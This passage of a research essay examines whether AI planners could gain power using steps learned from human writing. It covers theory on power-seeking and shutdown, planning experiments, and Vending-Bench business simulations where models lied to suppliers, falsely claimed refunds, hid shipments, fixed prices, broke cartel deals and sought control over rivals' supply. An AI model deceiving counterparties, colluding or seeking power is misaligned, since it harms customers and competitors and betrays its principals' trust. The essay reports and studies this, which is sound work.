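| Occupation | Average score above the mean (standard deviations) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, the heads of large firms would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the mean.

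The table is weak evidence about machines because it shows whom Swedish firms appointed, and the test may have missed abilities that matter in running a company. Edelman agreed in the discussion that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the article, and that good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term strategy is hard to find. He added that even if smarter chief executives would do better, short-term AI helpers might fully make up the difference.

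The argument about prediction also has gaps. Weather varies within a fixed range, but wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries, so an early lead in either can last. In a conflict, a planner only needs to see slightly further ahead than its opponent. One reader also objected that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that people cannot match, while the essay's title implies that there are none.

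Barak and Edelman also argue that if a system is rewarded only at the end of a task, and each step might lead to a dead end, the share of training attempts that teach it anything falls exponentially with the number of steps, just as a long plan's chance of success does. When they wrote this, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games, but it has since achieved more. Named steps also reduce the problem by shortening the sequence, although large steps will often be riskier than small ones.

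Their conclusion has mixed implications for a planner that borrows human strategies. If plans too intricate for people to follow add little, as they argue, a model limited to human steps loses little. Their account of history also favours borrowing. They write that Newton had an advantage over Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more of other people's work, and a model trained on human text can build on a large share of that work. But its human competitors can build on it too, and AI helpers could let them do short tasks as quickly and cheaply as the model does.

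A commenter who disagreed with Barak and Edelman about the overall risk had similar expectations about plans. If developers train a system to take many small, human-like steps, then train it a little more on whether it reaches the goal, the commenter expects it to take the same kinds of steps more competently. It would probably not adopt long plans made of steps that people could not recognise. Much longer training on results could produce stranger behaviour, but it might require a very large amount of computation.

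### When power is a useful means

The remaining objection is that knowing how to gain power gives an agent no reason to want it. Defenders of instrumental convergence reply that an agent with almost any goal would have a reason to want power, and Tarsney tries to find out how much of this he can prove. He imagines an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each way of acting produces a *lottery*, a list of the possible outcomes with a probability for each. The agent's power at any point is the range of lotteries it could bring about from there.

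The agent always chooses the lottery that is best on average by its own values, which Tarsney selects at random. The selection favours no outcome over another and rules out no pattern of values, except that it gives zero probability to an agent that finds all outcomes equally good. He then compares pairs of positions under four definitions of "more power":

| One position gives more power than another if | A random agent |
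|---|---|
| it offers all the other's lotteries and some extra ones | is more likely to choose it |
| it extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction | chooses it with probability 1 |
| it would offer all the other's lotteries and some extra ones if some outcomes swapped places | is at least as likely to choose it, but may be no more likely |
| it would extend the other's range in every direction if some outcomes swapped places | is more likely to choose it |

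If money improves an agent's chances at everything, it belongs in the second row, and the agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Tarsney admits that this assumption is somewhat idealised. In practice, most choices close off some possibilities and open others. A loan, for example, lets the shop owner buy stock but stops her from closing the shop whenever she likes. The first two definitions will therefore rarely rank real options.

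Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent will prefer. Suppose the shop has four possible futures: it closes, stays small, opens a second branch, or becomes part of a chain. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one future, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one future to one in two, leaving the others at one in six each. Both positions give the agent power, and which one it prefers depends on its goals. If it wants only to avoid closure, it prefers the first position, which guarantees this, while the second achieves it five times in six. If it cares only about joining the chain, it prefers the second position, which gives it a one in two chance instead of one in three.

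Instrumental convergence gives better predictions when an agent could gain *absolute power* or something close to it. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty. Every agent in Tarsney's framework finds this at least as good as any other position, and finds near-absolute power almost as attractive. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world of many competing powers, where even the strongest cannot hope for total control and seeking power is risky.

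Humans gain power by steps such as earning, borrowing and hiring, which have never given anyone absolute power. If a model can gain power only in these ways, the argument that it would want to is at its weakest. The argument would be stronger if the model could combine known steps, or run enough copies of itself, to have a real chance of controlling everyone.

Tarsney's agent also chooses among all the lotteries available to it, however hard they are to find, whereas a planner with limited computation chooses only among those it can think of. Learning the phrase "hire help" doesn't expand what such a planner could do in principle, but it may help the planner find a useful lottery. Tarsney's results therefore support the first premise, that some means are useful for almost anything, but don't show whether a particular planner would notice those means.

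### From a useful means to a motive

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates several claims that the leading defences of instrumental convergence conflate. One is that certain things would help agents reach a wide range of goals, and another is that agents are likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that showing that AI will cause a catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. He calls this claim *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*.

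A common argument that AI systems could disempower humans is that developers will deploy systems whose goals differ from ours. Thorstad replies that a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument requires systems that care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighs everything. Known examples of misplaced goals come from much simpler systems, such as a program that learned to collect keys for their own sake instead of using them to open chests. Russell imagines a superintelligent machine that gives everyone tumours so that it can test cancer drugs quickly. Thorstad says this assumes the machine would have a primitive understanding of instructions. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether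 it would give everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

A chat answer like that is weak evidence of how a model would behave with tools and a budget. Controlled tests of models' tendency to seek resources give better evidence. Still, Thorstad's reply is relevant to what a model learns from human writing. The text that describes how to borrow money also describes the duty to repay it, and accounts of bank robberies usually explain what is wrong with them. Training on human writing may therefore teach a model people's scruples along with their methods, though it also teaches the model stories of people who ignored those scruples and got rich.

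Thorstad then turns to formal results by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their example, an agent can enter a larger room, enter a smaller one, or shut down for good. They consider every way of rearranging the rewards among the possible states. At least as many rearrangements favour the larger room as the smaller one, and at least as many favour either room as shutting down. Turner and colleagues suggest that agents will therefore tend to resist shutdown, and conjecture that such agents will gather resources at others' expense.

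Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem favours going there. Either most agents would choose to count sheep forever, which would make the danger easy to remove, or a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, so counting states is a poor guide to what it will do. He makes a similar point about himself. He values helping an old woman across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. A person with those two values swapped is possible, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person.

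This last objection also limits what we can infer from Tarsney's theorems, which likewise treat every arrangement of values as equally likely. Tarsney acknowledges that he has not argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. Thorstad and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but denies that existing arguments show that AI systems would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. He has not shown that they won't, and Tarsney notes that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent sought power would be more than enough to worry about.

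Thorstad's criticism doesn't refute the claim that named steps are enough to gain power, because that claim is about what a model could do. A user can also supply the motive by telling a model to make as much money as possible. The model then has a reason to earn, borrow and hire, even if it has no goal beyond following the instruction.

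## Experiments on planning with human words

Researchers have mostly used simulated homes, mazes and simple games to test whether a model can carry out the steps it has read about. In these settings, an agent can easily try the same step hundreds of times, and a program can check whether it worked.

### Words as orders

Earlier work was more about the form of language than the knowledge in it. In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) built an agent with two policies, or rules for choosing what to do in each situation. The agent acted on a simulated surface with five objects, and each move pushed one object in one of eight directions. The high-level policy chose an English description of an arrangement, such as a red ball in front of a blue cube, and the low-level policy had five moves to produce it. In one task the agent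 received a reward only when ten conditions on the objects' positions all held at once, so an agent that pushed objects at random would hardly ever get any feedback.

The low-level policy had the same problem on a smaller scale, because it too earned a reward only for complete success. Jiang and colleagues worked around this with a program that generated descriptions matching the result of an attempt, so a failed attempt at one instruction counted as successful practice at another.

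The two-level agent learned all three of the main tasks, while an agent that chose single pushes learned two. Two established methods, in which agents set their own intermediate goals or build their own options, learned none.

Jiang and colleagues also looked at why the words helped. They trained the low-level policy on 70 percent of a set of 600 instructions, and it then completed about 21.5 instructions per 100 moves, both on those it had practised and on the rest. Another agent, which received each sentence as a numerical code that contained all the same information but did not keep the words separate, completed only about six. In a harder test, the word "red" never appeared in the first half of a training instruction but always appeared in the first half of a test instruction. The agent that read words completed 8.1 instructions per 100 moves, the one that read codes 0.8, and random pushing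 about 0.2. The first agent had trained on "red" only in the second half of sentences, so its result shows that it could partly recombine words in new positions, though on a very small scale.

This agent had no earlier training on text and learned what the words meant from the program's descriptions. People chose the 80 instructions that its high-level policy could give. That policy picked instructions by number, so the wording mattered only to the low-level policy that followed them. The experiment shows that words make good labels for skills, but it doesn't test whether an agent can learn from text which skills are worth having.

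Words may not be the best labels, either. In *Natural Language-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Inside-out Task Language Development and Translation*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2023) used a version of the same simulator and got better results with a language that a neural network had partly developed. Their agent had to move one of five balls to a given side of another, which makes 80 instructions. They wrote each instruction in 18 ways, giving 1,440 sentences, and kept half of the phrasings for testing. One network learned to describe any change in the scene in a "task language" of zeros and ones. Another learned to translate English into this language, and the policy then learned to follow the translations. The table gives the percentage of instructions that each agent completed.

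| What the policy received | Phrasings from training | New phrasings | Training phrasings with errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned task language | 99.9 | 78.3 | 76.3 |
| A separate code for each sentence | 86.5 | 47.6 | 62.1 |
| English, processed by BERT into zeros and ones | 64.0 | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| English, processed by BERT into ordinary numbers | 60.7 | 54.0 | 57.5 |

Pang and colleagues trained a high-level policy to arrange balls so that ten conditions held. The policy learned considerably faster when it gave instructions in the task language than when it chose from numbered English instructions, the method used in Jiang and colleagues' system.

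This is evidence against using English as the channel between two parts of an agent. English has many ways to make the same request, and a policy still learning to push balls must also learn that these are equivalent. Language models now handle paraphrase well, so this is probably much less of a problem. The result is weaker evidence against planning with human concepts. Pang and colleagues made the task language from 100,000 changes of scene, each with an English description. The network learned which features to encode by helping to guess words missing from those descriptions. One of its components responded mostly when the destination was the blue ball, and another when it was the purple one. So the network had developed a compact notation for distinctions that people had already described, and none of its symbols stood for a step that English lacks.

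### Plans that read well but do not run

Large language models made it possible to test whether a model had already learned the steps of a plan from text. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) gave models the name of a household task, such as "make breakfast", and one worked example of a different task. With no further training, the models had to list the steps. They were GPT-2, GPT-3 and other models of that period, which are far weaker than current ones.

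Huang and colleagues judged the plans for 88 tasks in two ways. A plan was *executable* if VirtualHome, a simulated home, could run it. This meant that it used only actions and objects the simulator recognised, in a possible order, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk. For *correctness*, ten people said whether the steps would complete the task. The first plans were in the model's own words. Huang and colleagues then added a procedure that translated them into permitted actions as the model wrote:

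1. The model receives, as its example, the task most like the new one from a collection of 204.
2. It proposes several versions of the next step.
3. A second, smaller model compares them with all 47,522 actions that the simulator permits and finds the closest in meaning. The choice also takes into account how likely the first model thought each version was.
4. The permitted action replaces the model's wording in the plan, so the model writes the following step with that action in view.
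5. The plan ends if no permitted action is close enough, or if the model has nothing to add.

| Source of the plans | Executable | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3, own words | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| Largest GPT-3, translated | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Codex (a model for writing code), own words | 18.1% | 64.9% |
| Codex, translated | 78.6% | 54.9% |
| People | 100% | 70.1% |

The models' own plans read well. People rated the largest model's plans slightly above human ones, but more than nine in ten of them would not run. Translation made most of the models' plans run but lowered both models' correctness ratings by 10 to 12 points. The ratings have standard errors of 5 to 8 points, so the size of that drop is much less certain than the gain in plans that run.

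The loss has several causes. Some of the models' steps contained several actions, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", and the smaller model was bad at finding a single permitted action to replace them. Some plans stopped too early because the simulator had nothing close to what they needed. To order a pizza, for example, a model may sensibly propose to search for a pizza shop and check out the order, but the closest plan people could write in VirtualHome was to walk to a computer, switch it on and type on the keyboard. That plan runs in the simulator but doesn't order a pizza. The people in the last row wrote their plans from the simulator's menu of actions, which helps explain why the ratings of human plans were only about 70 percent.

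Executability is also a poor measure by itself. The largest GPT-2 model, which is much smaller than GPT-3, wrote executable plans 39 percent of the time, mostly because it ignored the task and copied the example.

In the same year, SayCan avoided the problem by considering only actions the robot already had. It multiplies the language model's score for each action by the robot's estimated chance of completing that action from its current situation. Suppose a person asks a robot to wipe up a spill, and the model gives "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.5 and "go to the sink" a score of 0.3. No sponge is within reach, so the robot puts its chance of picking one up at 0.1 and its chance of getting to the sink at 0.9. The results are 0.05 for the sponge and 0.27 for the sink, so the robot goes to the sink, where it may find a sponge. The estimates can come from the robot's own earlier practice,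 which the language model has no knowledge of. They cover only the next action, so whether that action leads anywhere useful still depends on the language model's scores.

Borro, Riddle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics*, took this further by removing the translation. At each step, their program listed every possible action in a simulated home with about 450 objects. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, chose the best action from each batch of a hundred, then picked one from those winners. It tried ten common tasks 50 times each.

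Given only the lists, the model completed 41 percent of the attempts. It did better when it first drafted a whole plan and could refer to the draft while choosing actions, and drafting in the simulator's own language raised the figure to 69 percent. ProgPrompt, an earlier system in which the model writes its plan as a program, reached at most 47 percent on the same tasks. The comparison is rough because Borro and colleagues rebuilt the home from its documentation and added some rules of their own. The plans were consistently executable, so the 31 percent of attempts that still failed did so because the model chose the wrong actions. Restricting a model to possible actions therefore solves only one part of grounding.

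### Letting a planner test the model's suggestions

Ada, the system that Wong and colleagues built in 2023, gave the language model a smaller job. The model suggested which steps might exist, and other programs decided whether they were any good. For a set of tasks, the system works as follows:

1. The language model reads a task and a description of the objects present, and drafts a plan. It may use names of actions that the system doesn't yet have.
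2. For each unknown name, the model writes a definition that includes the action's effects.
3. The model translates the task into a formal goal, and a conventional planning program called Fast Downward looks for a sequence of the defined actions that should reach it.
4. For each action in the sequence, a search tries small moves until it brings about the promised effects or runs out of its allowance. The system remembers which moves worked, which makes later searches quicker.
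5. The system discards actions that failed too often or appeared in too few plans, then goes through the unsolved tasks again.

The last step removes suggestions that are sensible in general but wrong for the particular home. For example, one of the model's suggestions was to clean objects with just a towel, but the simulator counted an object as clean only after it was washed in the sink.

Wong and colleagues tested Ada on *Mini Minecraft*, a simplified game of gathering materials and making tools, and on 223 tasks from ALFRED, a simulated household. They compared it with three other ways of using the same model, GPT-3.5. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

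| System | Mining | Crafting | Mining and crafting combined | Household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Model states the goal, and a search looks for small moves | 31 | 9 | 9 | 21 |
| Model lists the sub-goals in order | 33 | 36 | 6 | 2 |
| Model writes the skills as computer code and orders them | 15 | 39 | 10 | 2 |

The second row shows how much named steps help a search program. Without them, the search solved 9 percent of the crafting tasks. The combined tasks take up to 26 steps, and Ada solved them using only actions it had learned on simpler tasks.

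The third row shows that the names help little without a reliable way of ordering them. The model often identified the right sub-goals but lost track of things like whether the robot's one gripper was already holding something. Wong and colleagues modelled this version on SayCan, but it is not SayCan itself, so its 2 percent score is little evidence of how well that robot system worked. The version that wrote code accumulated hundreds of separate skills, which made it harder to choose among them, as the formal work on planning predicts when there are too many options.

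Ada recovered almost exactly the eight household actions that ALFRED's designers had written by hand, such as heating, cooling, cleaning and slicing. The only one it sometimes got wrong was slicing, which works with either of two kinds of knife. This is good evidence that a language model can supply whole steps, including their conditions and effects, for ordinary activities. Many of Ada's failures came from carrying out the steps. For example, its routine for placing an object was not precise enough to put a tall bottle on a shelf of the right height. People's requests were also sometimes ambiguous, as when they said "table" in a home with several.

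The scoring was somewhat generous because a task counted as solved if any of four interpretations of the goal led to success. People had also supplied a command for moving straight to any location.

### Work since 2025

In *Option Discovery Using LLM-guided Semantic Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Shek and Tokekar (2025) used a language model to help a simulated robot learn its own options. Before training, OpenAI's o1 read a description of a maze and listed sub-goals, such as fetching a key, switching on a remote control and going to the door. The robot then learned an option for reaching each one by trial and error, without consulting the model again.

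The method that used the language model's list of sub-goals succeeded in 100, 95, 100 and 82 percent of attempts in four mazes. A method that builds up chains of skills without advice managed 86 percent in one maze, where the robot only had to fetch a key and take it to a lock, and failed completely in the others. Two further methods failed in all four. The other three mazes required at least three things in the right order, and there the model's list seems to have made the difference. But the instructions to the model included the constraints of the task and some worked examples, so part of the order may have come from the people who wrote them. None of the other methods received sub-goals from a model or a person, so the comparison shows that a sensible list helps a great deal, but not whether a language model writes better lists than an engineer would.

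In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) tried to make their planning system rely less on people. The earlier version, TheoryCoder, planned well in video games, but someone had to write its large steps by hand for each new kind of game. In TheoryCoder-2, GPT-4o writes them after seeing the opening position. People still describe the goal and provide a few examples from an unrelated toy problem, such as an action "eat" that requires something uneaten and leaves it eaten. Ahmed and colleagues say the examples are crucial because current models have trouble making steps the right size on their own.

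GPT-4o also writes a program that predicts the result of each small move, and programs that check whether a condition such as "the door is unlocked" holds. As in Ada, Fast Downward plans with the large steps and a search finds the moves for each one. The system keeps its steps from one game to the next, so the language model processes fewer tokens. The figures below are for BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with keys and doors.

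| Level | TheoryCoder-2 | TheoryCoder-2, starting afresh at each level | o4-mini planning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a key | 8,588 | 8,588 | 2,405 |
| Unlock a door | 33,116 | 33,116 | 5,705 |
| Both skills, layout 1 | 1,961 | 44,725 | 40,960 |
| Both skills, layout 2 | 2,528 | 45,175 | 49,973 |
| Both skills, layout 3 | 2,454 | 45,017 | 29,791 |
| Total | 48,647 | 176,621 | 128,834 |

Learning the two steps took about 42,000 tokens, and using them three times took about 7,000. This helps a planner with limited computation, but only if it reuses the steps. On the easy levels, o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025, succeeded with far fewer tokens by reasoning directly. Ahmed and colleagues report that every agent failed layout 2 and that only TheoryCoder-2 solved both of the others.

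A version that wrote its steps and plans in ordinary language instead of code used more than twice as many tokens as the full system over all the games. Its large steps often had needless small details mixed in, which defeats the purpose of large steps. English allows a speaker to mix levels, as in "open the shop and turn the key to the left", and a formal planning language can be stricter about keeping them apart.

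TheoryCoder-2 had trouble with doors in one version of the grid world, where the data listed an open door as "open_door" and a closed one as "closed_door". The programs GPT-4o wrote to check on doors relied on wrong assumptions, for instance that a door disappears from the list once it is open. When Ahmed and colleagues listed a single object called "door", with separate entries for closed and locked, the programs were consistently correct. The model surely had the concept of an open door in both cases, but a small difference in labelling was enough to stop it from connecting the concept to the data.

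### How well models plan unaided

Systems like Ada add a planning program because language models alone have been unreliable planners. Without one, o4-mini sometimes took about three minutes to answer on BabyAI's combined levels, and it still failed at least one of them. With high effort, it came close to TheoryCoder-2's success rate on some tasks but took far longer.

In January 2025, Borro and colleagues summarised earlier tests in which models had trouble even with simple planning tasks. The reasoning models of the time did better on small problems but not on larger ones. These models also did badly at judging whether a task had any solution, and at problems with disguised names, where the rules stay the same but a key might be called "object1". The planner Fast Downward treats both names the same way, but a language model loses the hint that keys open locks.

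So at least part of the models' planning skill rested on what words usually mean. This directly supports the idea that models inherit steps from language. A planner that relies on a word's usual meaning will do well when that meaning fits the situation, but may go wrong otherwise. For example, "hire" usually implies that the person hired will turn up, so a plan may fail if they don't. The models' weakness in recognising impossible tasks would matter for something like a loan application that no bank will ever approve, where it is useful to stop early.

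These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models have come out since, so the failure rates may not apply to today's models. The door problem may last longer than the others, because it comes from how a particular program stores its data, which a model can't learn from general reading.

### From kitchens to power

For household tasks, there is strong evidence that text supplies the steps. GPT-3 could name steps that people accepted, and GPT-3.5, with a planner to check its suggestions, could define nearly all the steps that a simulated home requires. There is much less evidence that text can be used to predict how often a step will fail and what it will cost. The planners in Ada and TheoryCoder-2 treat each step's result as certain, so neither system needed a failure rate, but an owner deciding whether to hire does need one.

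In each case the grounding came from outside the language model. VirtualHome had a list of permitted actions, SayCan had estimates of feasibility, and Ada could test steps by trying them. Computer-based tasks offer some of the same aids. An online shop's control panel is a list of permitted actions, and an agent gets immediate feedback when a form rejects a missing postcode, as it would in a simulator. Grounding may be easier there than in a kitchen, where the steps involve handling physical objects.

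Testing steps by trial works less well outside a simulator. Suppose Ada's method required five attempts at "hire help" before it kept the step. In the earlier example, a search took 26 days on average and cost $50 a day, so five attempts would take 130 days on average and cost $6,500. The attempts also would not be independent, because applicants can read reviews left by the last person hired, whereas a failed attempt at heating an egg in a simulator does not make the next one harder or easier.

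The ALFRED tasks also need only eight large actions, and success is easy to check, such as whether a hot egg is on the table. A shop owner needs far more actions and may not find out for a year whether hiring a second employee was a good idea. Simulated appliances also work for any user, whereas banks, suppliers and voters decide whom to deal with and may change their minds when they learn they are dealing with a machine.

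*Mini Minecraft* most resembles gaining power, because each new tool lets the agent do more. For example, an agent that has made a sword can use it to get feathers from a chicken. But the agent is alone on the map, so no one competes with it for iron ore, raises the ore's price, or questions why it made a sword.

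## Controlled tests of making money, persuading and coordinating

Several recent experiments had models deal with suppliers, rivals or an audience, which the simulated kitchens and mines lacked. Their results need careful reading, because a model that can do something won't necessarily do it.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) defines *capability* as an agent's ability to perform an act and *propensity* as its tendency to attempt the act. An assistant in a shop may be able to email a rival and suggest that both raise their prices, yet never do it unless the owner asks. Another may suggest it every week without ever getting a rival to agree.

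An experiment's instructions largely determine whether it measures only what a model can do or also what it chooses to do. Telling a model to persuade someone to donate tests whether it can, whereas telling it only to make money also shows which steps it picks. To find out whether it would take a particular step unprompted, researchers have to leave that step out of the instructions or forbid it.

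### A year with a vending machine

The best-known test of making money is a simulation from Andon Labs, a company that studies AI models by having them run small businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the first version, in which an agent orders stock for a vending machine, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each task is simple, but the agent has to keep doing them correctly over a run of more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. Every model also had runs that went badly wrong, because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or drifted into what Petersson calls a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. These failures did not cluster around the point when the model's context window filled up, so Petersson doubts that memory limits caused them.

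Small daily risks add up over a year, just as small risks at each step add up over a long plan. An agent with a 1 percent chance of failing permanently each day would have only about a 3 percent chance of lasting 365 days.

Petersson intended the test partly to measure whether models can acquire capital, which many scenarios of dangerous AI require. The current version is harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, it adds suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent, deliveries that arrive late or never, and customers who demand refunds. The agent starts with $500 and one machine, and its score is the money in its account after a simulated year.

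| Model | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

The first two figures come from *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, which reports Opus 4.6's balance as the February 2026 record and Gemini 3 Pro's as the previous record. The others come from two Andon Labs sources, the leaderboard in *Vending-Bench 2* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each figure is an average of only five or six runs. The leaderboard gives margins of error of roughly $1,000 to $2,100 either way, so the order of Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

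These results are good evidence that models can now carry out the steps of running a small retail business, not just name them. An agent that knew "compare suppliers" only as a phrase would not keep a vending machine in profit for a year while suppliers tried to cheat it. But Andon Labs chose the business and supplied the machine. Nobody tested whether the model would have picked vending machines, found a site, registered a company or borrowed the first $500. The best agent's balance grew by about $41 a day, and with a single machine it had little scope to keep reinvesting its profits and build a large business.

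### What the agents did to earn it

High scores came partly from dishonest bargaining. Claude World, a website that summarised Andon Labs' findings on Opus 4.6, reports that the model got a 40 percent price cut by telling a supplier it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. The model had in fact bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with the supplier afterwards. It also told a customer that it had processed a refund when it had not.

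In September 2026, Andon Labs found similar behavior in the newest models. Opus 5.5 calculated false price histories to show suppliers and misrepresented terms they had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

In *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026), the model had orders to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". It chose to lie to suppliers without being told to, but its orders came close to saying that any means would do. The result shows which steps a model takes under an unrestricted order to make money. It is much weaker evidence about a model that has an ordinary employer's instructions.

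### Deals between competing agents

In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 sold drinks on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. The Arena is therefore also a negotiation game in which, as in the board game Diplomacy, nothing forces players to keep their promises.

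The models quickly began fixing prices. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. In the San Francisco contest, according to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that nobody sell for less than $2.15 a bottle, when all three models were paying $1.50. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

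If customers notice prices, a seller can gain by undercutting the others by one cent. Suppose 90 people a day each buy a bottle from the cheapest machine and divide evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each of the three sellers would sell 30 bottles and make $19.50 a day in profit. A seller that drops to $2.14 would sell all 90 and make $57.60 a day until the others respond. Economists have long used this temptation to explain why cartels tend to fall apart, and businesspeople knew about it before economists did.

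The models often broke their agreements. TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised the TechCrunch story, reports that Andon Labs counted 11 breaches by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 abandoned one deal with Kimi K3 and did not mention it for a week, while Kimi K3 kept to the price and lost business to both competitors. Although nobody had suggested wholesaling, Opus 5 also offered its rivals bulk discounts on condition that they followed its retail prices. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, had planned something similar. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model writes of making a competitor dependent on it, with itself in control of the supply chain.

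All of these moves have ordinary names, such as price-fixing, undercutting, resale price maintenance (a supplier's control over what its customers charge) and lock-in. Bluffing about a better offer is an old haggling tactic. The most inventive move is supplying a rival with stock to control its prices. In the simulation, the agent combined "become a supplier" with "fix prices", but large firms did this long ago and competition lawyers have written about it at length. The strategies are therefore what one would expect from a planner that has taken its steps from human writing.

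However, Andon Labs' staff and journalists report the behaviour they recognise, and they recognise it because it has a name. If an agent had earned more by timing prices and orders in a way that matches no known tactic, the only sign would probably have been a slightly higher balance. A fair test would look for profits that the named tactics cannot explain, and none of these reports attempts that.

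Models also differ in whether they collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels than earlier models and earned less, and that testers found none of the earlier models' deceptive or power-seeking behaviour in it. Fable 5, which followed, was the only model to start price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude in any of their four Arena games. Four games are weak evidence, since a model that colluded in 30 percent of games would still avoid collusion in all four about a quarter of the time. But GPT-6 Sol won three of them, with an average balance of $10,530 against about $8,000 for each of the others, so a model can do well without a cartel.

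Opus 4.8 surely still knew how to fix prices, as earlier models and Fable 5 did. The models differed mostly in how inclined they were to do it, which depends on the training that follows pretraining on human text.

### Persuading strangers

Influence is easier to measure than wealth in one respect, because researchers can test it on real people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a persuader. The persuader was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Conversations typically lasted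 14 minutes.

To find people who could win, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a three-week tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

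| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion beyond the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In another eight hours of coaching, the debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions and could look up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, their messages were 19 percent longer and contained 54 percent more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

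The gap closed when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, which made it as persuasive as the coached debaters. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over it, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the AI's average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants were almost no likelier to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false.

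This result bears on whether inherited steps are enough, because the model won with a method the debaters also had. Its instructions told it to give people information, a strategy that earlier research had found effective, and it did so faster and in greater quantity than the debaters did. If rivals all know the same steps, a model would need this sort of advantage.

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked either to one of them or to Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI,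 and those who did gave more.

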